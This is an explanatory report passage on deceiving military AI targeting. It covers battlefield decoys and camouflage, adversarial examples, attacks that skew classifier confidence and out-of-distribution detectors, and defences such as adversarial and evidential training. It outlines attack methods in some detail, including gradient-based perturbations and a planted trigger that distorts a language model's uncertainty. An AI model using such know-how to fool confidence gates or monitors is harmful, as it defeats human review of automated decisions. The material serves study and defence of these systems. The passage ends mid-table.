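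The next month, Ukraine's 42nd Brigade found a dummy Kozerog launcher at a Russian position. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* gives the brigade's account of how the trick works. When Russian artillery fires, Ukrainian drone crews search for the weapon responsible. The Russians leave a dummy in view and hide the real weapon nearby, hoping the crews will stop searching once they find the dummy. In another case, they made a damaged tank look like the one that had just fired and hid the working tank under better camouflage in a separate shelter.

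This is M-deception aimed at people, and the brigade did not report any effect on a classifier. But software could easily make the same mistake. An exposed dummy would probably score higher than a well-hidden weapon, so a gate could act on the dummy while the real weapon waited in the review queue or fell below the detection cut-off.

Ukraine also uses decoys of the American Patriot air defence system, which two US air defence officers, Trevor Alexander and Christopher Burlison, describe in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Units build them from painted wood, metal and broken equipment. The decoys do not have to be perfect, because jamming and air defences force Russia to rely on cheap drones with low-resolution video. A crew stays near each decoy to move its parts and tends to it after a strike, which gives the Russians more reason to believe they hit a real system.

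As evidence of success, the officers cite Russian claims to have destroyed at least five Patriot systems by May 2025 and as many as five more later that year. Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October 2025 and was still operating Patriots. If each claim refers to a whole battery, at least three of the ten must be false. But Russia may have counted single radars or launchers as systems, or exaggerated for propaganda, so we can't tell from the total how many decoys its analysts mistook for real Patriots.

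Human review offers less protection against good dummies than against stripes, because a reviewer who sees the same blurry video may make the same mistake as the machine. Retraining is also harder, since developers need confirmed examples of fakes, and a model that learns to reject a dummy will also reject the real launcher if the two match in every feature the camera can resolve.

### Decoy drones

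The best-documented decoys are the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Russia launches them alongside the Shahed, a long-range attack drone whose Russian version is called the Geran. Maurin (2026) explains in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* that both decoys carry a Luneburg lens, a radar reflector that makes them look enough like armed drones that defenders treat them as threats. Gwara Media's *Russia shifts to massive waves of drone strikes, overwhelming Ukrainian air defense* adds that the Parodiya also flies at a similar speed.

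*Ukrainian Air Force reveals tactics of Russian drone attacks on Ukraine* (Romanenko, 2025) reports that the Ukrainian air force's spokesman put the split between armed drones and decoys at 50-50 in February 2025. Ukrainian officials began publishing approximate numbers of armed drones that September. The 2025 figures below come from *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026). The last row comes from Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. XIV*, which describes the non-Shahed-type drones as "largely" decoys.

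| Month | Drones launched | Share of decoys |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 5,643 | 42% |
| October 2025 | 5,298 | 42% |
| November 2025 | 5,447 | 38% |
| December 2025 | 5,131 | 40% |
| February 2026 | 5,059 | up to 37% |

The share of decoys varies with the size of the attack. On the night of 5–6 December, about 350 of 653 drones (54%) were decoys, while in small attacks the share can be as low as 20%. Anokhin counts every drone that did not hit a target as intercepted. If all 886 hits in December came from armed drones, decoys made up 49% of the drones he counts as intercepted.

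Identifying a decoy does not make it safe to ignore. Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones* quotes the air force spokesman warning that Gerbera decoys can carry explosives. Some decoys also film what they fly over, and Gwara Media reports that Russia uses them to locate air defences.

Maurin puts the price of these decoys below $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air missile costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars. For the price of one $500,000 missile, Russia could build at least 50 decoys. Ukraine responded with the Sting, an interceptor drone that costs $2,500. At that price, defenders can fire at everything and worry less about telling decoys from armed drones. But this works only against drones the interceptor can catch. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Russia raised its launches of jet-powered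 drones from about 350 in June 2026 to 1,500 in July, and that Ukraine's interception rate fell.

The decoys' benefit to Russia is hard to measure. Anokhin finds that drones generally have their lowest hit rates in the largest attacks, which also contain the highest share of decoys. But Russia combines those attacks with missiles, and the drones' main purpose in them is to exhaust the defences so that more missiles get through. Smaller attacks also tend to strike near the front, where defenders have less time to react.

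Retraining can't solve the problem that decoy drones create for a confidence gate. A radar classifier trained before decoys existed might wrongly label every decoy "armed" with a score of 0.95. If it were retrained on the December mix of armed drones and decoys but still couldn't tell them apart, it could at best give every drone a score of 0.60. A gate with a threshold of 0.90 would then send all of the roughly 166 drones on an average day to human reviewers, overloading their queue.

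### A false call for help

Maurin served in a command post at Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine. On the night of 5 January 2025, his side did not know whether it still held a trench that its soldiers were due to occupy the next day, but it knew the Russians were listening to its radio. Maurin radioed for help, pretending to be in the trench. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two figures leaving a bunker with a third, unarmed person, apparently a prisoner, and searching the trench. The Russians had gone to check, which revealed that they held the position.

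The call worked by creating doubt. A confidence gate also triggers a closer look when the system is unsure. If that means sending a drone or switching on a radar, an enemy could plant ambiguous objects and watch the response to learn where the sensors are and which inputs make the system unsure.

Maurin's story is one participant's account of how people reacted to a voice on the radio. He argues that armies should now aim deception at the whole automated chain of sensors and classifiers, but says that the effect on classifiers is his proposal and "not an observed result". He also has a commercial interest in the idea, because he founded Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys. He hypothesizes that a new decoy has its best chance on first exposure, before the other side has confirmed examples to train on, and that even a decoy that fails might use up analysts' time.

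### Chinese plans for deceiving AI

The Chinese military calls this kind of deception "counter-AI warfare". Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (November 2025) summarises Chinese military writing on the subject, including a May 2025 call in the newspaper *PLA Daily* to attack an enemy's data, algorithms and computing power at the same time. Attacks on data include coatings and emitters that copy another vehicle's radar, heat and engine vibration signatures. Attacks on algorithms use inputs designed to exploit a model's weaknesses. To exhaust computing power, an army can strike data centres or flood the battlefield with electromagnetic noise. Copying several signatures at once is a more serious threat to a gate than paint, because it could also fool a second sensor used to check the first.

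Defense One also describes a night exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert. The Blue force fired on what its sensors and AI-assisted targeting had identified as Red artillery. Many of the targets were decoy guns and imitated unit signatures, and Blue's fire revealed its own positions. Blue had lost more than half its fire units by the time controllers stopped the exercise. This explanation of the loss comes from the winning commander, who doesn't separate the AI's errors from those of the people using it.

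Chinese companies sell equipment that fits this doctrine. JX Gauss advertises full-size inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts, and Huaqin Technology sells camouflage against radar, infrared and visual sensors. RealAI offers software that automatically generates inputs to fool a model. The model's owner can use it to test the model, and an attacker could use it to prepare an attack. The companies' advertisements don't show how well these products work or who has bought them.

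Chinese writers worry about their own side too. In April 2025, *PLA Daily* warned commanders against depending on technology and recommended war games in which they practise overruling bad advice from AI.

### Does AI help the deceiver or the target?

Edward Geist and Marjory Blumenthal argued in *Military Deception: AI's Killer App?* (2019) that AI could increase the fog of war instead of reducing it. They thought AI could help deceivers by automatically planning deceptions and working out which false signals would most mislead an enemy. The spread of machine vision is another reason to expect AI to help deceivers. Drones running the same model share the same blind spots, whereas human observers differ from one another, so a disguise that fools one drone will probably fool most of the others.

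The opposing view is that deception cannot last because there are now too many sensors and models improve too quickly. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?* reports that Ukrainian AI can detect Russian hardware in 2.2 seconds. A dummy under constant observation has to look right from many angles for days. Zhang and colleagues add that once developers have detected a particular adversarial attack, they can often update the model against it easily. Maurin accepts that hiding alone no longer protects troops on the move, but he concludes that armies therefore need more deception.

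So far, the evidence suggests that retraining works better against camouflage than against decoys. A model can learn to recognize distinctive features such as stripes, but a good decoy has few of them. Adding independent sensors should help against both if someone has time to compare their outputs, but it also produces more detections than people can review.

Whether a decoy works depends largely on whether the side being deceived can wait before acting. Alexander and Burlison open their article with a scenario in which a Russian drone crew finds a Patriot radar, attack drones destroy it, and state media publish the video. Bloggers who study the footage then notice wooden missiles, a generator of the wrong type and a man calmly driving a tow truck up to the wreckage. All of these clues are visible on camera, but nobody looks closely until after the strike.

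## Why adversarial inputs produce confident errors

A good decoy tank gets a high confidence score because it looks like a real tank. But a classifier can also give a high score to an image that no person would mistake for a tank, and a barely visible change to an image of a real tank can lower its score. These last two problems come from the way neural networks turn an image into a score.

### Softmax has no value for "none of these"

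Softmax calculates the score for each class from the classifier's raw outputs, which can be any numbers:

score for class *k* = e^(*z*ₖ) / (e^(*z*₁) + e^(*z*₂) + … )

Here *z*ₖ is the raw output for class *k*, and e is about 2.718. Suppose a photo of a tank gives raw outputs of 8 for "tank", 3 for "truck" and 1 for "car". Softmax turns these into scores of 0.992, 0.007 and 0.001. A photo of a cow might give −2, −7 and −9. These outputs are all low, but the scores are the same because softmax depends only on the differences between the outputs. A score of 0.992 means that "tank" fits much better than "truck" or "car", but it can't show that none of the three fits.

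The score also rises quickly as the gap between the highest raw output and the others grows. With two classes, a gap of 2.2 gives a score of 0.90, a gap of 4.6 gives 0.99, and a gap of 6.9 gives 0.999. An attacker who can add a few points to one raw output can pass a threshold set at any of these scores.

Designers can add an "other" class, but then they need training examples of it, and it covers everything that isn't a vehicle.

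### How small changes add up

A simple classifier might tell trucks from tanks in images of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1 and adds up the results. A positive total means "tank" and a negative total means "truck". If a photo of a truck has a total of −5, the classifier answers "truck" with a score of 0.993.

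An attacker who knows the weights brightens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and darkens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount, which is less than 3 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. Each change adds 0.001 to the total, so 10,000 of them add 10. The total is now +5, and the answer is "tank" with a score of 0.993.

Random noise of the same size would typically move the total by only about 0.1, because most of the small changes would cancel out. A classifier can therefore handle dust and camera noise well but still fail against an opponent who chooses the direction of every change.

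Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the general rule. If the attacker can change each of *n* pixels by *ε*, and the average size of a weight is *m*, the total can move by

*ε* × *m* × *n*

The more pixels an image has, the less the attacker needs to change each one.

A stricter gate makes little difference in this example. Changing each pixel by just over 0.005 is enough to change the answer. Passing a gate at 0.90 takes a change of 0.0072 per pixel, and passing one at 0.99 takes 0.0096, only a third more.

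Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on real networks. They changed each pixel in images of handwritten digits by a quarter of the brightness range, which left the digits readable to people, and made smaller changes to small colour photos.

| Model | Wrong answers on altered images | Average confidence in those answers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, digits | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Deep network, digits | 89.4% | 97.6% |
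| Deep network, small photos | 87.2% | 96.6% |
| Deep network, digits, after training on altered images | 17.9% | 81.4% |
| RBF network, digits | 55.4% | 1.2% |

A confidence gate would have worked only for the radial basis function (RBF) network in the last row. An RBF network gives a high output only for inputs close to patterns it has learned, and its outputs don't have to add up to one. The network was wrong more than half the time, but its scores were so low that almost any threshold would have sent the mistakes to a person. However, its average confidence on unaltered digits was only 60.6%, and Goodfellow and colleagues could not train deeper networks of this type to be accurate.

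Averaging twelve networks, each trained from a different random starting point, barely helped. Together they were wrong on 91.1% of images altered to fool the whole group.

Goodfellow and colleagues thought deep networks were vulnerable because they behave almost like the linear classifier above. This explanation became popular, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicts its main assumption. A typical deep network is made up of many linear pieces, and the explanation assumes that an image and its altered version lie on the same piece. In the paper's tests they lay on different pieces, and the network switched pieces more often in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. Adding up small changes explains the attack exactly for a linear classifier, but is at best a rough guide to why it works on deep networks.

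### Confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a common type of network becomes more confident as inputs become less familiar, if the inputs are extreme enough, whereas people tend to become less sure.

Their theorem covers networks built from ReLUs, simple units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions and is linear within each one. If an attacker multiplies all the values of almost any input by a growing number *α*, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because there are only finitely many. From then on, the raw outputs change in proportion to *α*, and so does the lead of the top class. The attacker can therefore bring the confidence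 score as close to 1 as they like by increasing *α*. For example, if the lead is 0.5 × *α*, the score in a two-class problem is 0.73 at *α* = 2, 0.993 at *α* = 10 and 0.99995 at *α* = 20.

The only exception is when two classes have identical weights in that final region, which is very unlikely in a trained network. Recalibration doesn't solve the problem, because the standard method divides all raw outputs by a constant, and the lead still grows without limit.

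Pixel brightness is limited, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. To test how well this limit prevents overconfidence, Hein and colleagues scaled up the pixel values of random-noise images until the network was 99.9% confident, then cut the values back to the valid range. On four standard image collections, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images still had a confidence score above 0.95. The theorem also doesn't cover transformers, the design behind most current language models and many vision models, because they are not made of linear pieces.

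A ReLU network has no built-in rule that gives unfamiliar inputs low scores. Unfamiliar paint may well lower a detector's score anyway, as the experts who commented on Russia's striped trucks expect.

Hein and colleagues also tested a remedy. During training, they searched near each noise image for the version with the highest score and trained the network to give all classes equal scores on that version. This barely changed accuracy on ordinary images. The table shows average confidence for networks trained on the small CIFAR-10 photos.

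| Input | Ordinary training | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise altered to raise the score | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Photos altered to cause errors | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Ordinary photos from unfamiliar classes (CIFAR-100) | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The remedy nearly eliminated confidence in noise. It helped less with altered photos, which the score still separated from unaltered ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.51). It did not help with clear photos of unfamiliar things, which are the closest of the three to a military decoy.

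### Meaningless images and a 3D-printed turtle

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, looked for images that mean nothing to people but that a neural network classifies with very high confidence. They made random changes to images, kept the versions that raised the network's confidence, and repeated the process. For a network that read handwritten digits, fewer than 50 rounds produced images for each digit that looked like static but that the network classified as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence.

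A larger network, trained on 1.3 million photos in 1,000 classes, was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 rounds the median confidence score was about 22%, although images for 45 classes reached 99%. Regular patterns fooled it much more easily, with a median score of 88% after 5,000 rounds, about the same as for natural photos.

Many of these patterns contained a fragment of the real object. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. To score highly for a class, an image needs only the features that set that class apart from others, and Nguyen and colleagues found that repeating such a feature often raised the score slightly more. Builders of cheap decoys may also benefit, because they can concentrate on the few features that a classifier uses.

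The team then tried to fix this by adding a class for fooling images. The digit network learned to recognise the fooling images it had seen, but the same search kept finding new ones that fooled it, even after many rounds of retraining.

All of these attacks changed digital files. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) made physical objects that fool a classifier from many angles. They had full knowledge of the classifier and designed surface colours that would still fool it when the viewpoint, lighting and camera noise changed. They 3D-printed a turtle meant to be classified as a rifle and a baseball meant to be classified as an espresso, then took 100 photos of each.

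| Object | Intended wrong label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle, intended label "rifle" | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball, intended label "espresso" | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier correctly identified every photo of ordinary printed copies. Athalye and colleagues picked the false labels "rifle" and "espresso" at random, so the attack did not depend on the object resembling its false label.

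These percentages measure how often each label was chosen, so they don't show how many photos would have passed a gate at 0.90. They suggest that looking again from another angle offers little protection, since a system that took the most common label across many photos would still choose "rifle". The test used two small objects, presumably at close range, so it doesn't resolve the altitude problem that the RAND team had with its printed patches.

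### Changing the score but not the answer

In all of these cases, the attacker wanted a wrong answer. An attacker can also leave every answer unchanged and alter only the confidence scores.

A classifier answers "tank" whenever "tank" has the highest output, whether its score is 0.51 or 0.99. The images that get this answer form a decision region, and an image can move a long way inside the region without leaving it. In the simple truck-and-tank classifier, every total below zero means "truck", but a total of −0.1 gives a "truck" score of 0.52 and a total of −5 gives 0.993. Moving an image within its region often takes a smaller change than moving it into another region.

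Galil and El-Yaniv made image classifiers more confident when they were wrong than when they were right, without changing their accuracy. One network classified 77.7% of images correctly both before and after the attack, but after the attack, almost all of the answers in its most confident fifth were wrong.

The attack raised the network's average selective risk, which is the error rate among the cases a gate accepts, from 6.9% to 55.3%. The average covers gates that accept anywhere from 0% to 100% of cases, starting with the most confident. The result is close to the worst possible, because a network with the same accuracy that was more confident in every wrong answer than in any right one would average 55.8%.

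*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* found the same weakness in newer models that answer questions about images (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers set a gate to accept 10% of wrong answers on clean images, and under attack it accepted up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. The attacker had full access to the model and could change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness steps. When the attack targeted the gate directly, the accepted answers were less accurate than the model's answers overall in all twelve combinations of model and question set.

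Under attack, a gate can be worse than no gate in the sense that the answers it accepts have a higher error rate, even if fewer errors take effect overall. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong. The attacked gate accepts 400 answers, 160 of them wrong, and sends the other 600 to people. The error rate among accepted answers is 40%, compared with 20% without a gate. But if the reviewers catch all 40 errors in the answers they receive, 160 wrong answers take effect instead of 200. Choosing 600 answers at random for review would have prevented about 120 errors instead of 40.

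The strongest version of the attack assumes that the attacker knows which answers are right. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tried the attack without that knowledge on two confidence signals, and it still pushed the ranking below chance, to an AUROC between 0.26 and 0.46. The attack has to be computed separately for each image and does not carry over to other models. Compressing the image as a low-quality JPEG removed between a quarter and two thirds of the attacker's control over the score. The attack is mainly a realistic threat to systems that run a publicly available model on images an opponent can edit. An army that can only paint vehicles and build decoys has much less control.

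The four models were small by 2026 standards, with between 2 and 12 billion parameters. The main results cover seven signals computed from the models' output probabilities and internal states, but not confidence stated in words, such as "I am 90% sure." There is no obvious reason for stated confidence to be safer, since the model writes it after processing the same altered image, but this is an inference and not a measured result.

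For text-only models, Khanmohammadi and colleagues cite evidence that rewording a prompt can make a model's confidence a worse guide to which answers are right. They also cite a training-time attack that plants a hidden trigger to distort the model's uncertainty on multiple-choice questions.

### What adversarial training recovers

Adversarial training is the standard defence against altered inputs. At each step of training, developers look for the change within the perturbation budget that does the most damage to the current model, then adjust the model to give the right answer anyway. In symbols, they look for the parameters *θ* that achieve

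min over *θ* of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ *ε* of loss(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*) ]

where *f* is the model with parameters *θ*, δ is the change to the image *x*, and *y* is the true label. This procedure targets wrong answers, and it can leave confidence in the remaining errors high, as it did in the 2014 digit experiment.

Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, asked whether the same training also protects the score. Their theory says it should, because it makes models less confident overall. For a problem with two classes, let *z* be the true probability of the first class and *β* the amount by which an attacker can move the model's output. The best score for the model to give is then

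*z* − *β*(2*z* − 1)

If the true probability is 0.90 and *β* is 0.2, the model gives 0.74, so an over-confidence attack has to start from that lower score. The result assumes that training reaches a perfect balance between attacker and model, which real training may not reach.

The team then compared average confidence with accuracy for 23 adversarially trained models from a public ranking, 15 trained on CIFAR-10 and 8 on ImageNet. Most were under-confident on clean images. An over-confidence attack made 5 of the 15 CIFAR-10 models and 4 of the 8 ImageNet models over-confident, while the others remained under-confident or roughly calibrated.

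| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence, clean images | Average confidence, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, second-smallest range of movement | 86% | 47% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, older model | 87% | 78% | 93% |
| ImageNet, worst result | 56% | 57% | 84% |

The confidence figures in this table follow from the accuracy and calibration gaps that Ledda and colleagues report. The "range of movement" is their measure of how far an attacker can raise and lower a model's uncertainty. They consider the smallest range unreliable because that model's design can prevent the kind of attack they used from exposing its weaknesses.

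In the first row, the attack raised average confidence by only ten points, but the model was already 39 points less confident than it should have been. A gate with a threshold of 0.90 would probably send most of the model's correct answers to people. The operators could lower the threshold to restore coverage, but then the model's low confidence would no longer protect the gate. The attacker's limited ability to move the score would still help.

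Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. The 15 CIFAR-10 models classified between 80% and 94% of them correctly, while the two ordinary networks that Galil and El-Yaniv tested on the same dataset reached 93% and 95%.

A gate depends on the ranking, and an average that stays low doesn't guarantee a good ranking. Galil and El-Yaniv measured ranking for one adversarially trained network and for a group of ten networks that average their scores. The table gives the selective risk, averaged over all coverages, when the attacker has full knowledge of the model, for two limits on the change to each pixel.

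| Model | No attack | Change up to 0.05% | Change up to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet, ordinary training | 6.9% | 29.2% | 55.3% |
| EfficientNet, adversarial training | 7.3% | 14.5% | 57.0% |
| One ResNet50 | 7.0% | 26.9% | 55.5% |
| Ten ResNet50s together | 6.3% | 13.4% | 51.1% |

Both defences roughly halved the risk under the smaller attack and did almost nothing against the larger one, which amounts to only about one brightness step out of 255. Galil and El-Yaniv concluded that standard adversarial training gives no significant protection.

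These results do not necessarily conflict with those of Ledda and colleagues, who measured how far confidence moves on average. Galil and El-Yaniv measured whether errors end up with higher confidence than correct answers. They also used a network adversarially trained to improve ordinary image recognition, while Ledda and colleagues chose models that rank highly for resisting attacks. Together, the studies suggest that strong adversarial training limits the damage to confidence, but whether it keeps correct answers ranked above errors needs to be tested.

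Khanmohammadi and colleagues tried to defend vision-language models without changing them. They trained a small add-on, called a probe, to estimate from the model's internal state whether an answer was right, and to give the same estimate before and after an attack. For one model and question set, a lightly protected probe had an AUROC of 0.865 on clean images and 0.061 under attack. More protection raised the AUROC under attack to 0.385, still worse than guessing (0.5), and lowered it on clean images to 0.629. The best probe in any combination of model and question set reached 0.536 under attack. A probe can resist an attack only by ignoring the parts of the internal state that the attacker can change, and those parts also carry much of the useful information.

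One result was more encouraging. When the models gave long answers, ordinary probes on two of the four kept an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.62 under attack. The researchers could not explain why these two models differed from the others. A simpler score based on word probabilities failed on all four.

### Training the evidence as well as the answer

In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) compared several kinds of adversarial training by how well the resulting models work behind a gate. Their main measure is the share of all cases that the gate accepts and the model gets wrong, averaged over all thresholds. They averaged the results for clean images with those for images altered to cause errors.

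| Training method (CIFAR-10) | Accuracy | Accepted and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 68.1% | 7.9% |
| IKL-AT, a newer method | 69.9% | 8.0% |
| TRADES-AWP, the best earlier compromise | 70.3% | 7.7% |
| Evidential adversarial training | 71.8% | 6.5% |

The second method gives more right answers than the first but performs slightly worse with a confidence gate, because its confidence scores are worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A developer who looked only at accuracy under attack would choose the wrong model for a gated system.

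The last row is the method Sournac and colleagues propose. Their network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence for each class. The method adds one to each amount, then divides each result by the sum of the results. With three classes, evidence of 97, 0 and 0 becomes 98, 1 and 1, which gives a top score of 0.98. Evidence of 2, 0 and 0 gives a top score of 0.60, and no evidence gives 0.33 for each class. Unlike an ordinary softmax classifier, this network can indicate that no class fits, as long as it has learned to produce little evidence for unfamiliar images.

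Training aims to make the network produce evidence for the right class and little for the others on clean images, and to keep that evidence the same when an attacker alters the image. The method measures changes as ratios, so a rise from 10 to 20 counts as much as a rise from 100 to 200. Keeping the evidence stable limits how much an attacker can change both the answer and the score. If no class's total moves by more than about 5%, a score of 0.80 can rise to at most 0.88. Training is meant to keep such changes small, but guaranteeing this would require a certified bound.

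Without the second goal, average accuracy in one set of tests fell from 71.5% to 20.1%. Giving that goal too much weight makes the network worse at both answering and ranking.

Better accuracy doesn't fully explain the improvement. In one comparison under attack, the evidential model was slightly less accurate than IKL-AT (55.4% versus 56.2%) but still had a lower share of accepted errors (10.7% versus 11.3%).

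These gains are modest. The evidential model was right on about 88% of clean images, several percentage points below ordinary networks, and it was wrong on almost half of all images under attack. Sournac and colleagues used only small images, in 10 or 100 classes, and their main tests used attacks designed to change the answer. The method still needs testing against attacks that keep the answer and alter the score, which could do more damage to the ranking.

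### When the operator fakes the doubt

The organisation that runs a model can also manipulate its confidence, and it isn't limited to small changes to the input because it controls the model itself. Rabanser shows that manipulating uncertainty can hide errors or deny service while accuracy stays high.

A lender, for example, could train its model to be unsure about applicants from one district. The model might still be right about 95% of them but report a confidence of only 0.60. The gate would send them all to a manual process that takes months, and the lender could say it was just being careful. Checking the model's accuracy would not reveal the problem.

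Rabanser's proposed defence has two parts. The first is a calibration audit, which compares confidence with accuracy on a set of reference cases. In the lender's case, the gap would be 35 points. The second is verifiable inference, which lets the operator prove cryptographically that a particular model produced a given score. This stops the operator from showing auditors one model and using another on customers. The proof is zero-knowledge, so the operator doesn't have to reveal the model's parameters.

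The audit can find faked doubt only about the kinds of cases in its reference set. It could also raise false alarms, since Ledda and colleagues measured a gap of 39 points in one model whose doubt was not faked. Auditors would have to check whether the gap is much larger for some groups than for others. The proof covers only the computation, so it would still be valid if an outsider had raised the score by altering the image.

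## Out-of-distribution detection under attack

A softmax classifier has no output for "none of these", so an obvious fix is to add an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which measures how closely an input resembles the training data. The machine then acts alone only if the confidence score passes its threshold and the detector rates the input as familiar. A striped truck that the classifier scored at 0.95 could still go to an analyst.

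Out-of-distribution detection helps with many inputs that are unusual by accident, but it helps much less against an adversary, who can optimise an input to fool the detector in the same way as the classifier.

### Four ways to measure familiarity

The simplest detector uses the highest softmax share:

*S*(*x*) = max over *k* of *p*ₖ(*x*)

Here *p*ₖ is the softmax value for class *k*, and the detector flags an input as unfamiliar if *S* falls below a threshold. The detector adds nothing to a gate that already uses the softmax value as its confidence score, because *S* and that score are the same number.

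The energy score goes back one step to the raw outputs *z*ₖ:

*E*(*x*) = −*T* × log( e^(*z*₁/*T*) + e^(*z*₂/*T*) + … )

*T* is a constant, set to 1 in the simplest case. A low energy means a familiar input. The tank photo from the last section had raw outputs of 8, 3 and 1, and the cow photo had −2, −7 and −9. Softmax gave both a top score of 0.992. Their energies are −8.0 and +2.0, so the energy score separates them easily. Gursoy and Mansard (2026) note in *TriScore* that energy often beats the softmax share in large tests because it keeps information about the overall size of the outputs.

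The Mahalanobis distance uses the network's features, the list of numbers *h* that its second-to-last layer computes from an image. Developers calculate the average features *μ*ₖ of each class in the training data, and a matrix *Σ* that describes how features vary within classes. The distance to class *k* is

*D*ₖ(*x*) = (*h* − *μ*ₖ)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*ₖ)

and the detector uses the distance to the nearest class. Dividing by the usual variation makes a shift in a stable feature count for more. If one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and another a standard deviation of 10, and the two are uncorrelated, a shift of 5 in the stable feature gives a distance of 25, while the same shift in the variable feature gives 0.25. A variant called the relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a single cluster fitted to all the training images together.

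A generative model can also estimate how probable an image is under the training data. One type predicts each pixel from the pixels before it and adds up the results:

log *p*(*x*) = log *p*(*x*₁) + log *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) + log *p*(*x*₃ | *x*₁, *x*₂) + …

An image with a low likelihood should be unfamiliar, but this test can fail badly even without an attack. In 2018 researchers found that models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to photos of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photos. A likely reason is that smooth, simple images are easy to predict pixel by pixel, whatever they show. The Mahalanobis distance is also equivalent to a likelihood, since minus half of it is the log-probability of the features under a bell-shaped distribution, up to a constant. It tends to work better because it models features instead of pixels.

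### Performance on ordinary unfamiliar inputs

Researchers usually test detectors on two image collections. The model has trained on the first, whose test images count as familiar, and images from the second count as unfamiliar.

CIFAR-100 (familiar) against CIFAR-10 (unfamiliar) is a popular hard pair because both contain similar-looking small photos and only the classes differ. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) reports an AUROC of 0.98 on this pair for the Mahalanobis distance with a large vision transformer, compared with about 0.96 for humans. The softmax share of the same network reached 0.94. The Mahalanobis distance reached 0.99 when the unfamiliar images were house numbers, which look nothing like the training photos. By 2024 the CIFAR pairs were close to solved. *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized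 Embeddings* (Mirzaei and Mathis, 2024) lists an AUROC of 1.00 for a method called DHM, whichever of the two collections was familiar.

Detection is harder on larger and more varied images. In October 2026 Gursoy and Mansard compared their own detector with fifteen others on ImageNet, using four networks and five collections of unfamiliar images. CADRef, which compares an image's features with those typical of its predicted class, had the best average AUROC, 0.87. No detector was best on all four networks, and some that did well on one nearly failed on another. ASH, for example, fell to 0.52 on a vision transformer, where guessing would score 0.5.

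A gate can have a good AUROC and still make many errors. In *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) measured an AUROC of 0.92 for maximum softmax probability on CIFAR-10 against six unfamiliar image datasets. But a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar images also accepted 52% of the unfamiliar ones. Outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to score all classes equally on a large set of unrelated images, cut the 52% to 4.5%.

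These results also depend on clean images. When Mirzaei and Mathis added random noise to both datasets in the CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 test, DHM's AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.58. A cheap drone camera might produce similar noise in poor light.

### Attacks in both directions

Chen and colleagues attacked out-of-distribution detectors in two ways. In one of their examples, a small change to a photo of a mailbox makes the detector accept it as familiar, and the classifier then labels it a stop sign. In the opposite attack, a small change to a photo of a real stop sign makes the detector reject it. With a confidence gate, the mailbox attack could cause an error that no person reviews, while the stop sign attack sends a person a case that the machine would have handled correctly.

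The attack starts with a random change within the perturbation budget and calculates how each pixel affects the detector's score. It then moves every pixel a small step in the direction that makes the score worse, trims any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats this ten times. The budget was 1/255, or one brightness level per pixel. The table shows the AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset.

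| Detector | No attack | Both collections attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax share | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| ALOE, trained on attacked images | 0.98 | 0.91 |

An AUROC of 0.10 means that the detector ranked the altered images backwards nine times out of ten.

The attack did less damage to networks trained only on traffic signs, which look very different from the unfamiliar images in the test. For these networks, the Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.98 to 0.70. But a threshold that accepted 95% of the altered signs still accepted every altered unfamiliar image.

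Fort asked whether larger and better networks resist such attacks. He changed 128 unfamiliar images, again by at most 1/255 per pixel, and did not alter the familiar ones.

| Detector (CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10) | No attack | Unfamiliar images attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax share | 0.94 | 0.27 |
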